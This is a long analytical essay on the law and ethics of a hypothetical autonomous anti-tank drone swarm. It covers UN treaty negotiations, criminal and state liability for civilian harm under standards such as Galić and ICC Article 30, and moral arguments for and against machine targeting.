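France has long rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons because they would act outside any human chain of command, while remaining willing to allow partially autonomous ones under conditions. The example swarm would probably count as partially autonomous, since a commander sets its target type, boundary and time limit. Excélsior reports that on 22 October 2026 France was among 50 countries that described human control over the use of force as urgent.

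A week later, on 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. It passed with 163 votes. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. China says it favours a binding treaty once conditions are ripe. An analyst at the French Institute of International Relations told the newspaper that China's position was deliberately ambiguous.

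The vote was lopsided but had limited effect, because the 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus. A majority of them, 70 by Human Rights Watch's count in September, already supported negotiating a binding treaty, but that wasn't enough at the review conference in Geneva. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate of 21 November refers to developing an instrument over two years.

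Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one.

### What the text would mean for an anti-tank swarm

If states adopted the September text as a treaty, it would cover the example swarm. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. An integrator therefore couldn't avoid the treaty by saying that the swarm was mainly for reconnaissance. Nor would it help to say that operators would normally supervise it, since a swarm that attacks unless someone vetoes the strike can still attack by itself.

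The desert launch is harder to classify. The commander has identified a particular column, which the experts treat differently from a class of targets. But the same munitions can search for any tank, and the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the text covers them however the commander uses them. A state that wanted to argue otherwise would probably have to build a version that can attack only the designated column.

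The requirement for control and human judgement would probably not ban the original launch by itself, since Russia and Türkiye have already said they read it loosely. The requirement to understand the expected effects constrains more, because nobody can meet it for the example swarm until the military runs the tests a weapons reviewer would demand.

The draft that Human Rights Watch commented on also listed an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Türkiye's delegate gave her own reading of a paragraph on mission parameters on the last day, which suggests that the rule on changing parameters survived in some form. That rule could restrict the swarm in ways its integrator might not expect. If the software lowers its threshold near the end of the flight so that spare munitions have something to attack,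 it has changed what counts as a target, and on a strict reading, only a person may do that. The swarm also has no recall, so if deactivation were required, its owners would have to argue that self-destruction after 30 minutes is good enough.

The deleted references to design and development could matter more for swarms than for most weapons. During design, the integrator decides how many munitions must agree, whether the swarm attacks if the operator doesn't respond, and what happens when the link fails. A commander can later choose where and when to use the swarm but can't restore a human decision that the design left out. The text's provision on legal reviews could catch some of this, though Türkiye reads it as going no further than each state's existing duties.

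The ICRC wants a stricter treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects. Targeting tanks would help a swarm comply, and the swarm could be legal if tests made its effects predictable and commanders used it in places like empty desert.

Any such treaty is at least two years away, and the states most likely to field large swarms may not join it. In the meantime a government can write the important conditions into its own approval of the weapon: a named combining rule, no strike without approval wherever civilians may be present, and a maximum number of munitions per supervisor.

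## Deciding whether fielding or launching it is reckless, and who answers

Suppose the commander launches the example swarm over the 60 square kilometres anyway, and it destroys six tanks and six civilian vehicles. The launch was probably an unlawful attack, but not every breach of the targeting rules is a crime. Whether a court could convict anyone depends largely on what each person knew beforehand.

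Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that nobody has yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. A court hearing the first such case would have to use rules that judges developed for snipers, gunners and militia leaders.

### Four states of mind

Criminal law grades blame by what a person knew and wanted. The examples below assume a quarry with working excavators inside the search area.

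| Standard | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The commander doesn't check the map and never learns of the quarry |
| Recklessness | Knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk | The commander knows that the software often mistakes excavators for tanks, and launches hoping that it won't this time |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm without wanting it | The commander is sure that the swarm will hit excavators, and accepts this as the price of destroying the tanks |
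| Intent | Wanting the harm | The commander wants to kill the quarry workers and uses the swarm to do it |

Many continental European systems also use *dolus eventualis*, which is close to recklessness. It covers someone who foresees that harm is possible and accepts it. A commander who sincerely trusts that nobody will get hurt may be reckless without meeting this test, although countries define the boundary differently.

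Hardly anyone who launches the swarm will want to hit a tractor, so most cases would depend on whether the court accepts recklessness or requires knowledge. The two best-known international courts differ on this.

### Galić and Article 30

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo for nearly two years from September 1992. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried him for a campaign of shelling and sniping. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures them. According to the tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. The appeals judges agreed, according to Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes.

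The case supports prosecuting the swarm's commander less strongly than that definition suggests. The judges convicted Galić of spreading terror among civilians, a crime that requires specific intent, and dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians because the terror conviction covered them. They also held that prosecutors must show that the attacker was aware that the victims were civilians and, if there was doubt, that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. Unlike a sniper, the swarm's commander never sees the targets. A prosecutor would have to argue that it is enough for the commander to know that 200 civilian vehicles are in the area and that the swarm will mistake some of them for tanks.

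The International Criminal Court (ICC) instead applies Article 30 of its statute, which requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Judges at the International Criminal Court have disagreed about whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers *dolus eventualis*. Pre-trial judges in Lubanga ruled in 2007 that it does, as Badar (2009) describes in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. Pre-trial judges in Katanga avoided relying on the concept a year later. Pre-trial judges in Bemba rejected it in 2009, and the Katanga trial judges did the same in 2014. In the passage quoted by Case Matrix Network, the trial judges set the standard at "virtual certainty", meaning that the person finds it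 "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the harm will not occur.

Some scholars still dispute this reading. Badar reports in a later article that the German law professor Kai Ambos considers the Bemba judges' idea of *dolus eventualis* "by no means the only one". Ambos thinks versions requiring firmer awareness of the consequence may fit within Article 30. But the words "will occur" favour the strict reading, and a defence lawyer could now cite a trial judgement to support it.

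Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that neither Additional Protocol I nor the ICC's statute contains a separate crime of failing to distinguish between military and civilian targets, and neither makes it a crime to neglect precautions. Courts have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in the Ntaganda case. But that crime fits someone who aims at civilians better than someone who aims at tanks and accepts a risk to civilians.

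### What the commander knew about the error rate

Suppose first that testers have told the commander the swarm has a 5% false-positive rate. If errors are independent and the swarm examines each vehicle once, the chance that it mistakes none of the 200 civilian vehicles for a tank is 0.95²⁰⁰, about one in 28,500. Even after hitting all ten tanks, the swarm would have two munitions left for other vehicles. A commander who understands this is reckless under the Galić definition, and may even meet the ICC's standard of virtual certainty.

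The commander, however, may take "a 5% false-positive rate" to mean one bad strike in 20, which would give an average of 0.6 bad strikes from twelve munitions and a 46% chance of at least one. Someone who believes that is still taking a substantial risk but isn't virtually certain of causing harm. The wording of a briefing could therefore determine whether the ICC can convict. There would be much less room for this defence if the briefing included the words "expect to hit about six civilian vehicles".

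An average error rate can also hide differences between conditions. If the software makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten but misidentifies half of all civilian vehicles on the tenth, when there is fog, its average rate is 5%. A commander who knew this would have good reason to expect no wrong strikes on a clear day, but would know that dozens of wrong declarations were coming on a foggy one.

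Defence lawyers could also argue that an attack wasn't necessarily directed at civilians just because it was certain to harm them. The law allows some attacks that are certain to kill bystanders, provided the deaths are not excessive. Prosecutors could reply that the tractor driver differs from a bystander near a tank because the munition was aimed at the tractor itself. That reply seems good if the software's choice of target counts as part of the commander's act. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* examines when the law can treat a strike by such a weapon as anyone's act. The ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon would help the prosecution here.

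Now suppose the testers reported a 1% rate. The chance of at least one wrong declaration is still 87%, but a 13% chance of harming nobody is hard to reconcile with "nigh on impossible". The ICC would probably acquit. A court that accepts recklessness could convict, unless it found the risk justified, perhaps because the tanks were about to attack a town. (The ban on indiscriminate attacks has no such exception, so the launch could be unlawful without being reckless in the criminal sense.)

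The chance of at least one wrong declaration reaches 99% at a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. No court has said what percentage counts as virtual certainty, and judges would probably resist setting one.

Finally, suppose nobody tested the combined weapon and the commander has no figure. Article 30 protects the commander almost completely, because it is very difficult to be virtually certain of a result that nobody has estimated. Under a recklessness standard, liability depends on what the commander thought. A commander who knew that the swarm was untested and the roads were busy was aware of a serious risk, but one who believed that "approved" meant "tested" was probably only negligent.

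| What the commander knew | Chance of at least one wrong declaration | Reckless? | Virtually certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 5% | Over 99.99% | Yes | Arguably, if the commander understood the figure |
| The rate is 1% | 87% | Probably | Probably not |
| Nobody has tested the combined weapon | Unknown | Yes, if the commander knew this and recognised the danger | Almost certainly not |

A strict knowledge requirement therefore gives commanders a reason not to ask for test results. Many national courts counter this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Article 30 doesn't mention deliberate ignorance.

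Accepting recklessness wouldn't solve the whole problem either. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), a study of semi-autonomous weapons and AI-supported targeting, Bo argues that a risk-based standard would better capture the guilt of a person who knowingly accepts that civilians may die. But she concludes that most cases would not meet even this standard, because working with such systems changes what people notice and understand. For example, a commander who sees ten tank symbols on a map may never consider that the drones could hit tractors instead.

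### Whether failing to test is itself reckless

Fielding or launching the swarm without an operator is arguably reckless because the recognition software's approval relied on an operator's check. Anyone who knows this also knows that removing the operator creates a danger, even if nobody has measured it. Captive flight tests could measure the risk in a few weeks, so it is hard to justify leaving drivers exposed to it.

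On the other hand, a lack of tests doesn't by itself make a weapon dangerous. An untested swarm endangers nobody while it sits in a warehouse, and very few people if it is sent over empty desert. The software's earlier results may also justify some confidence, and an army about to lose a city may not have weeks to spare for testing.

Omitting the tests is therefore not reckless in itself, but it can make later decisions reckless. A commander who launches a swarm into traffic knowing it is untested takes the risk without finding out how large it is. An official who issues the swarm to ordinary units without limits does something similar, though less directly. If that official cancelled the tests because a bad result would have stopped the programme, a national court might treat the official's ignorance of the risk as knowledge of it.

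Deciding to field the swarm is unlikely to be a war crime by itself, because no attack has taken place. The official who made the decision may be liable sooner under national law, for offences such as dereliction of duty or endangering life.

### When nobody can stop the attack

In Bo's hypothetical, a weapon programmed to hit tanks heads for a bus full of civilians, and its operator, aware of the risk, lets it continue. Most national legal systems can convict someone for failing to act if they had a duty to act. The ICC's position is less certain, because its statute has no general rule on omissions and the drafters deleted a proposed one.

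A person is liable in this way only if they were able to act. Nobody can recall the example swarm, so a commander who learns five minutes after launch that buses have entered the area commits no crime by failing to stop it. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* says that without human control, as here, there may be nobody to hold accountable. A prosecutor would instead have to argue that the launch itself was reckless, because the swarm could not be recalled and buses might use the roads below.

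Adding a supervisor gives someone a duty to act, but that person may not be the right one to blame. In the supervised launch, declarations could come so close together that the supervisor had ten seconds for each. Bo draws on Madeleine Elish's research into aviation accidents, in which pilots were still blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo also uses the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier decisions made inevitable. If the supervisor misses the eighth tractor in two minutes, that is arguably a forced error.

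### The integrator, the makers and the reviewer

The integrator knows that the finished weapon has no operator to catch mistakes, but the makers of the separate parts may not. If the integrator tells the army this and supplies honest test results, the army is responsible for most of what follows. If it hides a 5% error rate and describes the swarm as "fully approved", the commander may be innocent because of a mistake of fact, and the integrator's staff become the more plausible defendants. ICC law allows a court to convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent.

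It would still be difficult to convict the swarm's developers of a war crime. A person who assists a crime is liable at the ICC only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who wants to destroy tanks doesn't have that purpose. The court also has no jurisdiction over companies. National law offers other routes, including manslaughter charges and lawsuits over defective products, but governments often protect their suppliers. In the United States, a military contractor can escape liability for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail, unless the contractor concealed dangers it knew about.

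The parts makers are further removed. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia, which made the small computers found in the Zaporizhzhia drones, told the New York Times that it designs them for civilian robotics and does not sell them in Russia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that Nvidia says it can't track each device once resellers have it. Selling a general-purpose computer to students and robotics firms is not reckless just because an army could buy one second-hand.

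The maker of the swarm's recognition software might have a good defence if its manual says that an operator must check every result and the integrator ignores that instruction. But the maker can no longer rely on the manual if it learns that the integrator plans to ignore it and then retrains the software for the swarm.

The reviewer's liability is mostly theoretical, because Article 36 addresses states. Bo cites Gaeta's argument that if the duty also binds the individuals who develop or adopt a weapon, a serious failure to carry it out could make them criminally responsible. A reviewer who approved the swarm after reading only five old certificates would be an obvious candidate for criminal liability, but one who relied on test results that the integrator had falsified would not.

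### Senior commanders and the state

Command responsibility makes military superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the ICC's statute, it applies if a superior knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, so the rule looks like a way to hold senior officers responsible for the swarm.

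Command responsibility doesn't make a general answerable for what the swarm itself does, because the rule requires a crime by a subordinate and a munition can't commit a crime. Bo cites an article by Alessandra Spadaro whose title begins "A Weapon is No Subordinate". The human who launched the swarm is a subordinate, but if that person was only reckless and the court requires knowledge, there may be no crime for the general to answer for. The rule would apply if a general knew that a junior commander was deliberately launching swarms at civilian traffic and did nothing.

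The state is easier to hold responsible, at least in principle. A state is responsible if it breached an international obligation through conduct attributable to it (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2022). The general rules on state responsibility don't require proof that any official was at fault, although the specific obligation breached may. They also cover breaches during development. A state bound by Article 36 that fields the swarm without reviewing it has therefore breached its obligations even if the swarm never harms anyone.

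*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) concludes that military AI raises no unique problem for the law of state responsibility, even if it complicates individual responsibility. This is mostly persuasive, since a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whichever officer or engineer made the mistake. However, *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) notes that lawyers have long debated whether a state violates the principle of distinction only if the attack on civilians was deliberate. If so, a state could raise much the same defence as its commander, that the attack was not deliberate.

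Some scholars prefer state responsibility to individual liability, while others consider it inadequate. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats the two forms of responsibility as complementary. A finding against the state can bring compensation and changes to the weapon, but it doesn't punish the official who cancelled the tests. Enforcement is also difficult because international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and injured civilians can seldom bring one themselves.

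### How many hands can leave nobody liable

Criminal courts generally have to find the required state of mind in one person. Suppose a tester knows that the software mistakes 40% of diggers for tanks, the integrator knows that no operator will check, and an intelligence officer knows that the quarry is operating. The commander knows only that there are ten tanks and that the weapon has passed review. Together they have enough information to know that the swarm will probably kill quarry workers, but no one person does, so a prosecutor may have nobody to charge with recklessness.

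Philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. With the swarm, though, the gap comes more from how the organisation divides its information than from the machine's independence.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that autonomous weapons are a concern only if the accountability gap they create is larger than the existing one, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes than people do.

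Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and most military AI works with people. She also objects to treating the existing gap as inevitable. Calling a death a "mistake" can hide a series of failures that someone could have corrected.

Heller is right that an honest mistake shouldn't become a crime just because a machine was involved. But his comparison with a soldier's mistake doesn't fit the swarm well. The soldier doesn't know beforehand that the particular belief he acts on is wrong, whereas testing a swarm produces an estimate of how many civilian vehicles it will hit. A commander who has received that estimate can foresee those strikes.

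### Proposed remedies

Boulanin and Bo want states to set out in advance who must do what, when each person's role begins and ends, and how the roles fit together. For the example swarm, this scheme of responsibility might require the following confirmations before any launch.

| Role | What the person confirms in writing |
|---|---|
| Software maker | The uses and viewing conditions that its error rates cover |
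| Integrator | How the whole swarm behaves without an operator, including its measured false-positive rate |
| Reviewer | The approved software version and the places where the force may use it |
| Intelligence officer | What is in the search area, and when someone last looked |
| Commander | That they have read all of this, and how many civilian vehicles they expect the swarm to hit |

Such a scheme can't lower the ICC's standard, but it would make ignorance harder to claim, because the tester's knowledge of the diggers would reach the integrator and then the commander. The commander, who signs last, could still be blamed for other people's work, so each person's liability should depend on what they could personally check.

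In a chapter on meaningful human command, the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Commanders and experts would work through a weapon's likely decisions before a mission, without time pressure, and record what they authorise it to do. For a swarm, Devitt suggests running fast simulations with many different risks, then having people study the results and write guidance. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the swarm's actions with the directive.

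This would help show what the commander expected. But Devitt leaves the specific legal requirements and operational limits to later work, and accepts that a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander who signs a directive accepts risks on behalf of tractor drivers who have no say.

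Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *War Torts* (2022), quoted by Bo, that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap". Crootof would make states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful, and without proof of a crime. Bo also quotes her point that equipment, data and communication errors compound one another, which is a good reason not to make compensation depend on finding a single culprit.

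For the example swarm, such a rule would give the state a financial reason to test. Reducing the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would cut the expected number of civilian vehicles hit per launch from about six to two, which would lower the payments. Victims' families would no longer need to show the commander's state of mind. Critics can fairly object that a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense, and that states have little incentive to accept the rule. The rule would have to supplement criminal law, because compensation alone would leave a commander who knowingly launched into traffic unpunished.

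### What an investigator would need to know

The Ukrainians who investigated the Zaporizhzhia drone attack, which killed three people, had the unusual advantage of being able to read the drones' computers, which were unencrypted. Hindustan Times observes that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows an operator's choice, and differ only in its software. If the computers had been encrypted, the investigators might not have been able to tell which kind of drone they had.

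Even readable code answers only some of a court's questions. To decide whether anyone was reckless, or committed another crime, an investigator would need to establish at least the following:

- whether the petrol station was a military objective, for example because it supplied Russia's enemies at the front
- whether the drone hit the wall because of a navigation fault, damage, or a decision by its software
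- what earlier tests had shown about flying among buildings, and who had seen the results
- what the people who launched the drones knew about those tests and about civilians near the station

If the petrol station served only civilians and the operators knew this, they deliberately sent armed drones at a civilian object, and a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that anyone was reckless about the software. If the station was a lawful target, the case would depend on why the drone missed and what the operators expected.

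The wreckage might explain the crash, but knowledge of the tests would have to come from Russian records, messages or witnesses. The ICC can hear cases about crimes on Ukrainian territory even though Russia isn't a member, but in practice it can't make Russia hand over documents.

Boulanin and Bo think autonomous weapons should be used only if a strike can be traced back to the people behind it. They suggest that a ban could cover technical features that make this impossible, perhaps including machine learning that nobody can explain. Taken literally, that could exclude most modern recognition software. A more modest rule would require each munition to transmit its images, declarations and software version before impact. If the software misidentified a tractor as a tank, investigators would know about the error and could run the same images through the software again, though they might still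 not know why it happened.

### Reckless as built, or reckless as launched

Arguably, the people who assemble and field the example swarm are reckless before anyone launches it. They know that they have removed the operator who was supposed to catch the software's errors, and that nobody can recall the munitions. They also know that commanders in war often work with old information, so they can see that civilians may die without needing a particular map. They could reduce the danger with tests, a recall signal or human approval, so the risk is unjustified as well as substantial.

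The opposing argument is that a weapon's risk depends on where a force uses it. A car without brakes is dangerous on almost any road, but the twelve munitions that would probably hit six civilian vehicles in the example area would hit none in a stretch of desert that contains only tanks. Armies keep many weapons that would be reckless to use in a town, including heavy artillery, and storing them isn't a crime. Recklessness requires a substantial risk to someone, and only the facts of the launch show whether anyone was in the area.

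The second argument is the better account of criminal recklessness, but it holds only if something keeps the swarm out of traffic. An official can rely on it when fielding the swarm only for closed, empty areas, with a boundary built into the software. An official who gives the swarm to hard-pressed units without limits, expecting some of them to launch it over roads, cannot rely on it, because the decision to field the swarm already took that risk.

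## Weighing the moral case for and against

Suppose the integrator fixes the example swarm, and tests of all twelve munitions together show a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The reviewer and the commander both reasonably conclude that the law permits a launch over the 60 square kilometres. At that rate, the swarm mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank about once in every five launches.

Someone could still think the launch is wrong. Many people who want to ban autonomous weapons object to them regardless of their error rate. Others think that a force with such a weapon wrongs its own troops by not using it.

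### Aiming at tanks and not at people

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, John Canning, a chief engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, made an early proposal for avoiding the moral problem. He noted that forces kept an operator with every armed drone to avoid killing someone by accident, which made large numbers of drones too expensive. He proposed letting machines attack weapons by themselves and leaving attacks on people to human operators.

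He argues that destroying a weapon wrongs nobody, because a weapon isn't a person, and that if machines attack only weapons, enemy soldiers can save their lives by abandoning theirs. He concludes that a machine may attack weapons without an operator's approval, and he cites older examples, such as the guns that automatically defend ships against missiles.

But an incoming missile has no one aboard, whereas a T-72 tank has a crew of three, and a munition that pierces its armour will often kill some or all of them. So if it is wrong for software to select people to kill, it also seems wrong for software to select crewed tanks.

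Canning accepts that people may die "as a secondary consequence". Philosophers would defend him with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm you foresee but don't intend, if the aim is good enough and the harm isn't excessive. One test of intention is whether the attack would still succeed if the crew got out first. An attack meant to keep a tank out of an assault passes, because destroying the empty tank would achieve that. But a commander who launches the swarm because trained crews are harder to replace than tanks fails the test, even though the target profile describes only vehicles.

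The doctrine isn't the best defence of a tank profile, though, because an attacker may lawfully aim at tank crews anyway. Canning quotes a US military lawyer who saw no legal difference between targeting an armed man and targeting his gun. The profile matters morally because nearly everyone inside a working enemy tank is a combatant, which isn't true of people carrying rifles. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour.

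The claim that the crew has a chance to leave is harder to defend. Canning wanted his machines to warn enemy soldiers and use non-lethal devices to drive them away from their weapons before destroying the weapons. The example swarm gives no warning, so a crew may learn of the munition only when it hits. A force would be reluctant to add a warning because it would give the crew time to hide the tank or shoot back. But without one, the crew doesn't have the choice to leave that Canning's argument relies on.

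Nor does the distinction between objects and people help a farmer whose tractor the software takes for a tank.

### Whether machines would behave better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that soldiers often break the laws of war out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and that machines needn't have these emotions. He doesn't expect a machine to be perfect, but he thinks researchers should try to build one that breaks the laws less often than soldiers do, because it would save civilian lives.

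In one of his examples, according to ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), a robot pilot finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

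These are disturbing figures, but most of them concern troops who meet civilians face to face. The swarm would replace an operator looking at a vehicle on a screen, and the survey doesn't show how often operators mistake tractors for tanks. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, adds that flying a weapon remotely already removes soldiers from danger, and with it much of the pressure that leads to abuses. (Arkin worries that killing from a distance has its own effect, a numbness towards the victims.)

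Arkin gives six reasons why machines might do better, and they apply unevenly to the swarm:

- A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. A munition can do this too, unless its task-sharing software pushes it towards poor matches near the end of the flight.
- It doesn't feel fear or anger. This is true of every munition.
- It needn't fit new information to what it already believes, which Arkin thinks contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a swarm that counts the same declaration twice makes a very similar mistake.
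- It can have better sensors than a person. A cheap munition may have only one camera.
- It can combine information from many sources faster. The example swarm has only what its own munitions detect.
- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report abuses. The swarm works alone and sends nothing back.

Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". His robot pilot also has to detect the mourners at the cemetery, which the example swarm can't do. At a 5% false-positive rate, about half of the swarm's strikes hit civilian vehicles, and an air force would remove a human pilot with that record. His argument therefore supports a better weapon than the example swarm.

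The improved swarm is harder for his critics to argue against, because only about 2% of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles, and human targeting teams also make terrible mistakes. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how NATO accidentally hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a precise, satellite-guided bomb in 1999, killing three journalists. It isn't obvious that drone operators under pressure would hit civilian vehicles less often than the swarm.

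Asaro replies that software this good could advise an operator instead of replacing one. The operator would then have a chance to catch the remaining mistakes. This reply is strong where the radio link works, but a force whose link is jammed can't rely on an operator to check the software.

*Crimes of Dispassion* raises a different worry, that arguments like Arkin's idealise the weapons and ignore what automated killing does to the people who order it. They may lose some of their moral restraint when killing becomes an authorised routine. For example, a commander might at first launch the drones only over closed roads and empty woodland, then check the map less carefully after fifty launches without trouble. An error rate measured on a test range wouldn't account for this change in behaviour.

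### Whether every killing needs a human decision

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who co-founded a group that campaigns for robot arms control. His objection would apply even to a swarm that made fewer mistakes than any operator:

1. Taking a life is legitimate only if a person has made an informed and considered decision about that life.
2. A machine can sort targets into categories, but it can't give a life this consideration or take responsibility for ending it.
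3. When software starts an attack by itself, no person has made that decision.
4. Software must therefore not start attacks by itself, however accurate it is.

Asaro compares autonomous targeting with automated judgement in court. Applying the law takes interpretation, and a defendant has a right to have a person hear the case. He thinks we should reject an automated judge however well it performs, and that the laws of war similarly assume human judgement.

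Human Rights Watch makes a related objection, that algorithms "reduce people to data points". This doesn't quite fit a tank profile because the crew don't appear in the data at all, which Asaro's supporters might reasonably consider worse.

But the argument also condemns weapons that most people accept. A gun crew shelling a wood doesn't consider each soldier in it. Asaro acknowledges that mines and some guided missiles are precursors of autonomous weapons, and he could reply that these are wrong too, but few people think that every artillery barrage is wrong. The comparison with a court is also weak for soldiers, who have no right to a hearing before an enemy attacks them and may be killed in their sleep.

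Sparrow's 2016 paper offers a more modest version. He concedes that autonomous weapons in narrow roles, against particular kinds of target, might discriminate well enough to be used ethically, but he objects that they fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, what we do to someone must be directed at them as a person.

Sparrow admits that the strongest form of this objection depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a commander's tool for killing, then whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as the meaning of an insulting gesture does. He thinks such conventions matter, and still supports a ban. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

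Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the convention to change. They say that only a romantic about medieval chivalry now thinks artillery is unethical, and that people will get used to robots as they got used to self-checkout machines. They may be right about how people will feel, but getting used to a practice doesn't make it acceptable, as the bombing of cities in the Second World War suggests.

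Asaro's argument is easier to assess if we separate two reasons for wanting a person to decide. The first is that the person might notice something, such as a white flag or a bus, which is a very good reason to keep an operator over a swarm. The second is that we owe the victim a human decision even if it would change nothing. But that applies just as much to soldiers under an artillery barrage, so it can't rule out autonomous weapons without also ruling out barrages.

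### Whether anyone can deserve the blame

Sparrow first became well known in this debate for an argument about moral responsibility. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, we owe the dead that much respect, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

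He then imagines a robot that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. Its programmers couldn't predict this, the officer who sent it didn't control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. He concludes that it is unethical to use the robot if nobody can fairly take the blame. He compares the robot to a child soldier, who can make choices but can't bear full responsibility for them.

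This argument doesn't apply to the example swarm, because Sparrow is writing about future machines that form their own goals and learn from experience. He says that existing autonomous weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and the existing weapons he describes include LOCAAS, the munition that the example swarm most resembles.

Simpson and Müller reject the argument even for more advanced machines. They reply that adults who arm a child are fully responsible for what the child does, just as someone who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

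Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility beforehand, which they call a "blank check". For the swarm, this might be a defence minister. Families would then have someone to hold to account, but a minister whom the integrator had deceived about the tests wouldn't deserve the blame. The main difficulty with the swarm is that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people, a problem criminal courts also face.

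### How much error is tolerable, and who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller's own case for autonomous weapons compares them to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which the authors call its tolerance level. If the bridge meets the standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. They argue that the same can be true of a weapon that sometimes attacks the wrong person, provided that it meets two conditions:

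- It must expose the enemy's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would.
- That risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

To illustrate a tolerance level, they imagine a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They don't propose this as the standard, but it is useful for comparison. The improved swarm attacks nine tanks per launch, with 27 crew members, and on average 0.2 civilian vehicles. That is one civilian for every 135 combatants if each civilian vehicle carries one person, or one for every 68 if it carries two. The original swarm, at a 5% false-positive rate, attacks about one civilian for every three combatants.

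A single death also may not show whether a system meets its standard. One patient hallucinating after taking a malaria drug doesn't prove that the drug is too dangerous, because doctors need to know how many other patients hallucinated. Similarly, one burnt-out tractor doesn't show that the swarm is worse than promised. Over 100 launches, the improved swarm should hit about 20 civilian vehicles, and a force would have to count them to notice if the real figure were 60. Nobody would be counting with the example swarm, because it sends nothing back.

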